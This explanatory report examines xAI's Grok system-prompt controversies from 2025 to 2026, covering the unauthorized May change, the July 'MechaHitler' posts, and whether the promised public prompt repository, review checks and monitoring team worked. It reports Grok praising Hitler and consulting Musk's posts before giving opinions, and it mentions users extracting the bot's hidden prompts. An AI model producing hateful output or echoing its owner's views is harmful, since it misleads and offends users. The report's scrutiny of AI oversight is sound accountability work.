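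An employee could also have acted for reasons other than pleasing Musk. VentureBeat mentioned a political stunt, a disgruntled worker and a failed experiment. Somebody who sincerely believed that a genocide was happening would have had a reason to make Grok bring it up, but would presumably have wanted Grok to affirm it more firmly. A prankster or saboteur would have been satisfied with making xAI look ridiculous, and the day after Musk's post about the crosses was a good time to do it. If the wording that Grok gave Tufekci was genuine, the instruction to raise the topic "even if the query is unrelated" would suit a saboteur better than a loyal employee. But nobody has claimed responsibility for a prank, and xAI would have had an obvious interest in announcing that it was the victim of one. In February, Babuschkin had been quick to mention that the culprit came from OpenAI.

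## Did the promised remedies work?

After someone changed Grok's prompt in May, xAI promised to prevent a repeat. In a statement on 15 May, reprinted by VentureBeat, it made three commitments. It was "publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub", a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It was also setting up a "24/7 monitoring team" to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed, so that it could "respond faster if all other measures fail".

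Outsiders can partly check xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts. They can read the files on GitHub, see when xAI changed them and compare them with prompts that users have extracted from the bot. They cannot observe code review, which happens inside the company, and xAI's statement did not describe the new checks. If no further unauthorized change becomes public, the checks may have worked, or nobody may have tried to get around them. Outsiders can judge the monitoring team's work only indirectly, by how long bad answers stay up.

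### The first files

xAI put the first files online within about a day. Volcengine's copy, dated 16 May, covers the chat assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" feature on X and the @grok account. The instruction to be "extremely skeptical" attracted attention at once, and The Verge put it in the subheading of *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The article also noted that, of the major AI companies it had checked, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only ones to have made their prompts public.

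Before xAI published Grok's instructions on GitHub, outsiders usually had to rely on what Grok told them about those instructions. With the published files, anyone could quote the line about skepticism, criticize it and test its effect. But the files are templates, so they do not show the text that software fills in when they run. They were also copies that xAI posted by hand, so a change could reach Grok's users without appearing on GitHub.

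### The test in July 2025

Seven weeks later, publishing Grok's prompt at first worked as intended, because people outside xAI could read the altered text, which they had not been able to do in May. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the public prompt to tell Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on 7 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by the next morning, users were accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right.

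On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler in its posts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behavior appeared to stem from the new instructions, and that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. Willison also guessed that the new lines had caused the problem, in an entry now collected in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*.

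xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to an "upstream code path", meaning software that does its work before the model writes a reply, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. KEYT quotes some of the faulty instructions, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

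The same day, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about political correctness was not in the history of the published prompts. If xAI's account is right, people who had studied the repository blamed the wrong lines because the lines responsible were not in it. There is some support for that account in xAI's decision to publish a version of the "politically incorrect" line again soon afterward, with an added demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Bringing the line back would have been reckless if the company thought it had made Grok praise Hitler.

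Willison called xAI's manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and wanted the repository to update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. That would stop employees from posting a change late or forgetting to post it, but it might not have been enough in July. xAI referred to a code path and to "deprecated code" it had since removed, which suggests that the faulty lines were outside the main prompt files, in which case an automatic copy of those files would have missed them too. To catch a case like this, xAI would have to publish all the standing instructions its software gives the model, wherever they are stored.

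The July update also raises doubts about the promised review. xAI had called the May change unauthorized, but it did not say the same of this one. A second person may have reviewed the update and approved it, or at least failed to see what it would do. The update may also have skipped review, which would mean the new checks had failed within eight weeks. Or reviewers may have treated it as ordinary code rather than a change to the prompt. xAI's public account does not seem to settle which of these happened.

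The evidence on monitoring is somewhat clearer. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), the update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so a 16-hour run would have ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July, or 6 p.m. in New York. Czopek reports that Grok disowned its earlier posts around then and wrote an hour later that it was working to remove them. xAI froze the @grok account that evening, although people could still use the bot privately.

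The July update was live for 16 hours, and the offensive posts may have started well into that period. But they were public, and a team working around the clock should have been able to find them about as quickly as reporters did. xAI had promised a faster response, but its response in July was not obviously faster than the one in May.

Better control of the prompt might not have been enough. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that changing the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, and that its ability to do so with Grok suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", that is, in the trained model underneath. Publishing and reviewing prompts does little to fix problems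 in that model, and The Decoder noted that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data.

### What the published prompts made possible

A few days after its apology, xAI used the repository much as it had promised. Users had found that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial question. xAI added a line telling it to rely on "independent analysis", not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On 15 July, Willison linked to the exact change on GitHub. He also noticed when xAI later added three words to a related instruction, so outsiders could follow at least some edits closely.

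The New York Times made more ambitious use of Grok's old prompts in September 2025. According to The Decoder, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers send text to the model directly. They ran the questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used since May. This let them compare the answers that different instructions produced, without relying on what Grok had happened to post at the time.

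By the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, mainly on government or the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times that FlowingData reproduces. That leaves at most about six of the 41 questions on which Grok's answers had not moved. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but leaves out the more surprising result that those answers had shifted further left while xAI was trying to move Grok right.

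One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the 6 July prompt, which included the "politically incorrect" line, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

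The shift was not steady. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions. It gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompts, not just the training, caused much of the slant.

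The test is only as good as the record of the prompts. The published history lacked the lines that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, so nobody could recreate that episode from the repository alone. A question sent through the API also arrives without the X thread that @grok would normally see. Still, the Times had shown a limit of xAI's promised checks. They were meant to stop employees from changing Grok's politics without permission, but the company had apparently approved most of the changes in this test.

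### The record since 2025

xAI's promise covered "our Grok system prompts" without exception, but some never appeared in the repository as far as is known. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* describes several that came to light after the July episode, when Grok exposed them. One told a companion character that it was "a crazy conspiracist" who spent a lot of time on the message board 4chan. Another complaint about secrecy is weaker. In July 2025, an anonymous subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version available for $300 a month, refused to show its prompt. Willison passed this on, then added that the cause might be a display bug.

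In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited xAI with "regularly" releasing the full text of its prompts. It listed files for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Explain, the @grok account and the API, and found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The institute also misdated the February 2025 incident to 2024.

But the updates appear to have stopped that same month. A late September 2026 copy of SpaceXAI's GitHub page lists the repository's last update as 18 November 2025, one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests. By August 2026, the company had reached Grok 4.6, according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026* (2026). xAI very likely changed at least one prompt over all those versions, since it had changed @grok's instructions several times in July 2025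 alone.

The same page shows that the company was still using GitHub for other projects, updating both its code for X's "For You" feed and its coding tool as recently as 10 September 2026. It also lists 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits for the prompt repository, where the public was supposed to give feedback. The company does not appear to have explained why it stopped updating that repository. In June 2026, its *Trust & Safety* page listed model cards, safety evaluations and its risk framework as things it publishes, but did not mention system prompts.

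The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still says that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts. It corrects the date of the February incident and gives the repository's last update as December 2025, a few weeks later than GitHub does. By either date, xAI had posted nothing for about half a year when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. "Regularly" seems to be left over from the previous edition. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have explained the gap.

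Willison was closer to the evidence when he wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, although he had linked to xAI's files himself the year before. Anthropic's record also has gaps, since it omits descriptions of the model's tools and does not cover the API. But Anthropic logs its changes and had posted a prompt for Opus 4.7, its current model at the time. A reader who opens xAI's repository today finds what look like Grok's instructions, with no warning that they are probably out of date.

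The gap makes xAI's other disclosures harder to use. In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI says it tested the model with "our production system prompt", but the card doesn't include that prompt or link to it. A few lines can change Grok's answers so much that a reader would need the exact text to know what the tests measured and whether they still apply.

### The European code

xAI has also made a commitment to the European Union that involves system prompts. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help AI companies comply with its AI Act. Under Measure 7.1 of the chapter on safety and security, companies that sign it describe in a "Model Report" how they intend a model to behave, and this description includes "providing the system prompt". xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign that chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).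 The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that it did, and that it signed neither of the other two, on transparency and copyright.

This does not replace the promise of May 2025, because the Model Report goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public. xAI may be giving regulators the prompts that it no longer posts on GitHub, but there is no public information either way. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that assessors of such reports check whether a company has left out the prompt for any of its products, and whether the prompts it supplied are largely inconsistent with those that outsiders have extracted. That comparison could expose a case like July 2025's only if somebody had extracted the missing lines from Grok during the 16 hours they were in use.
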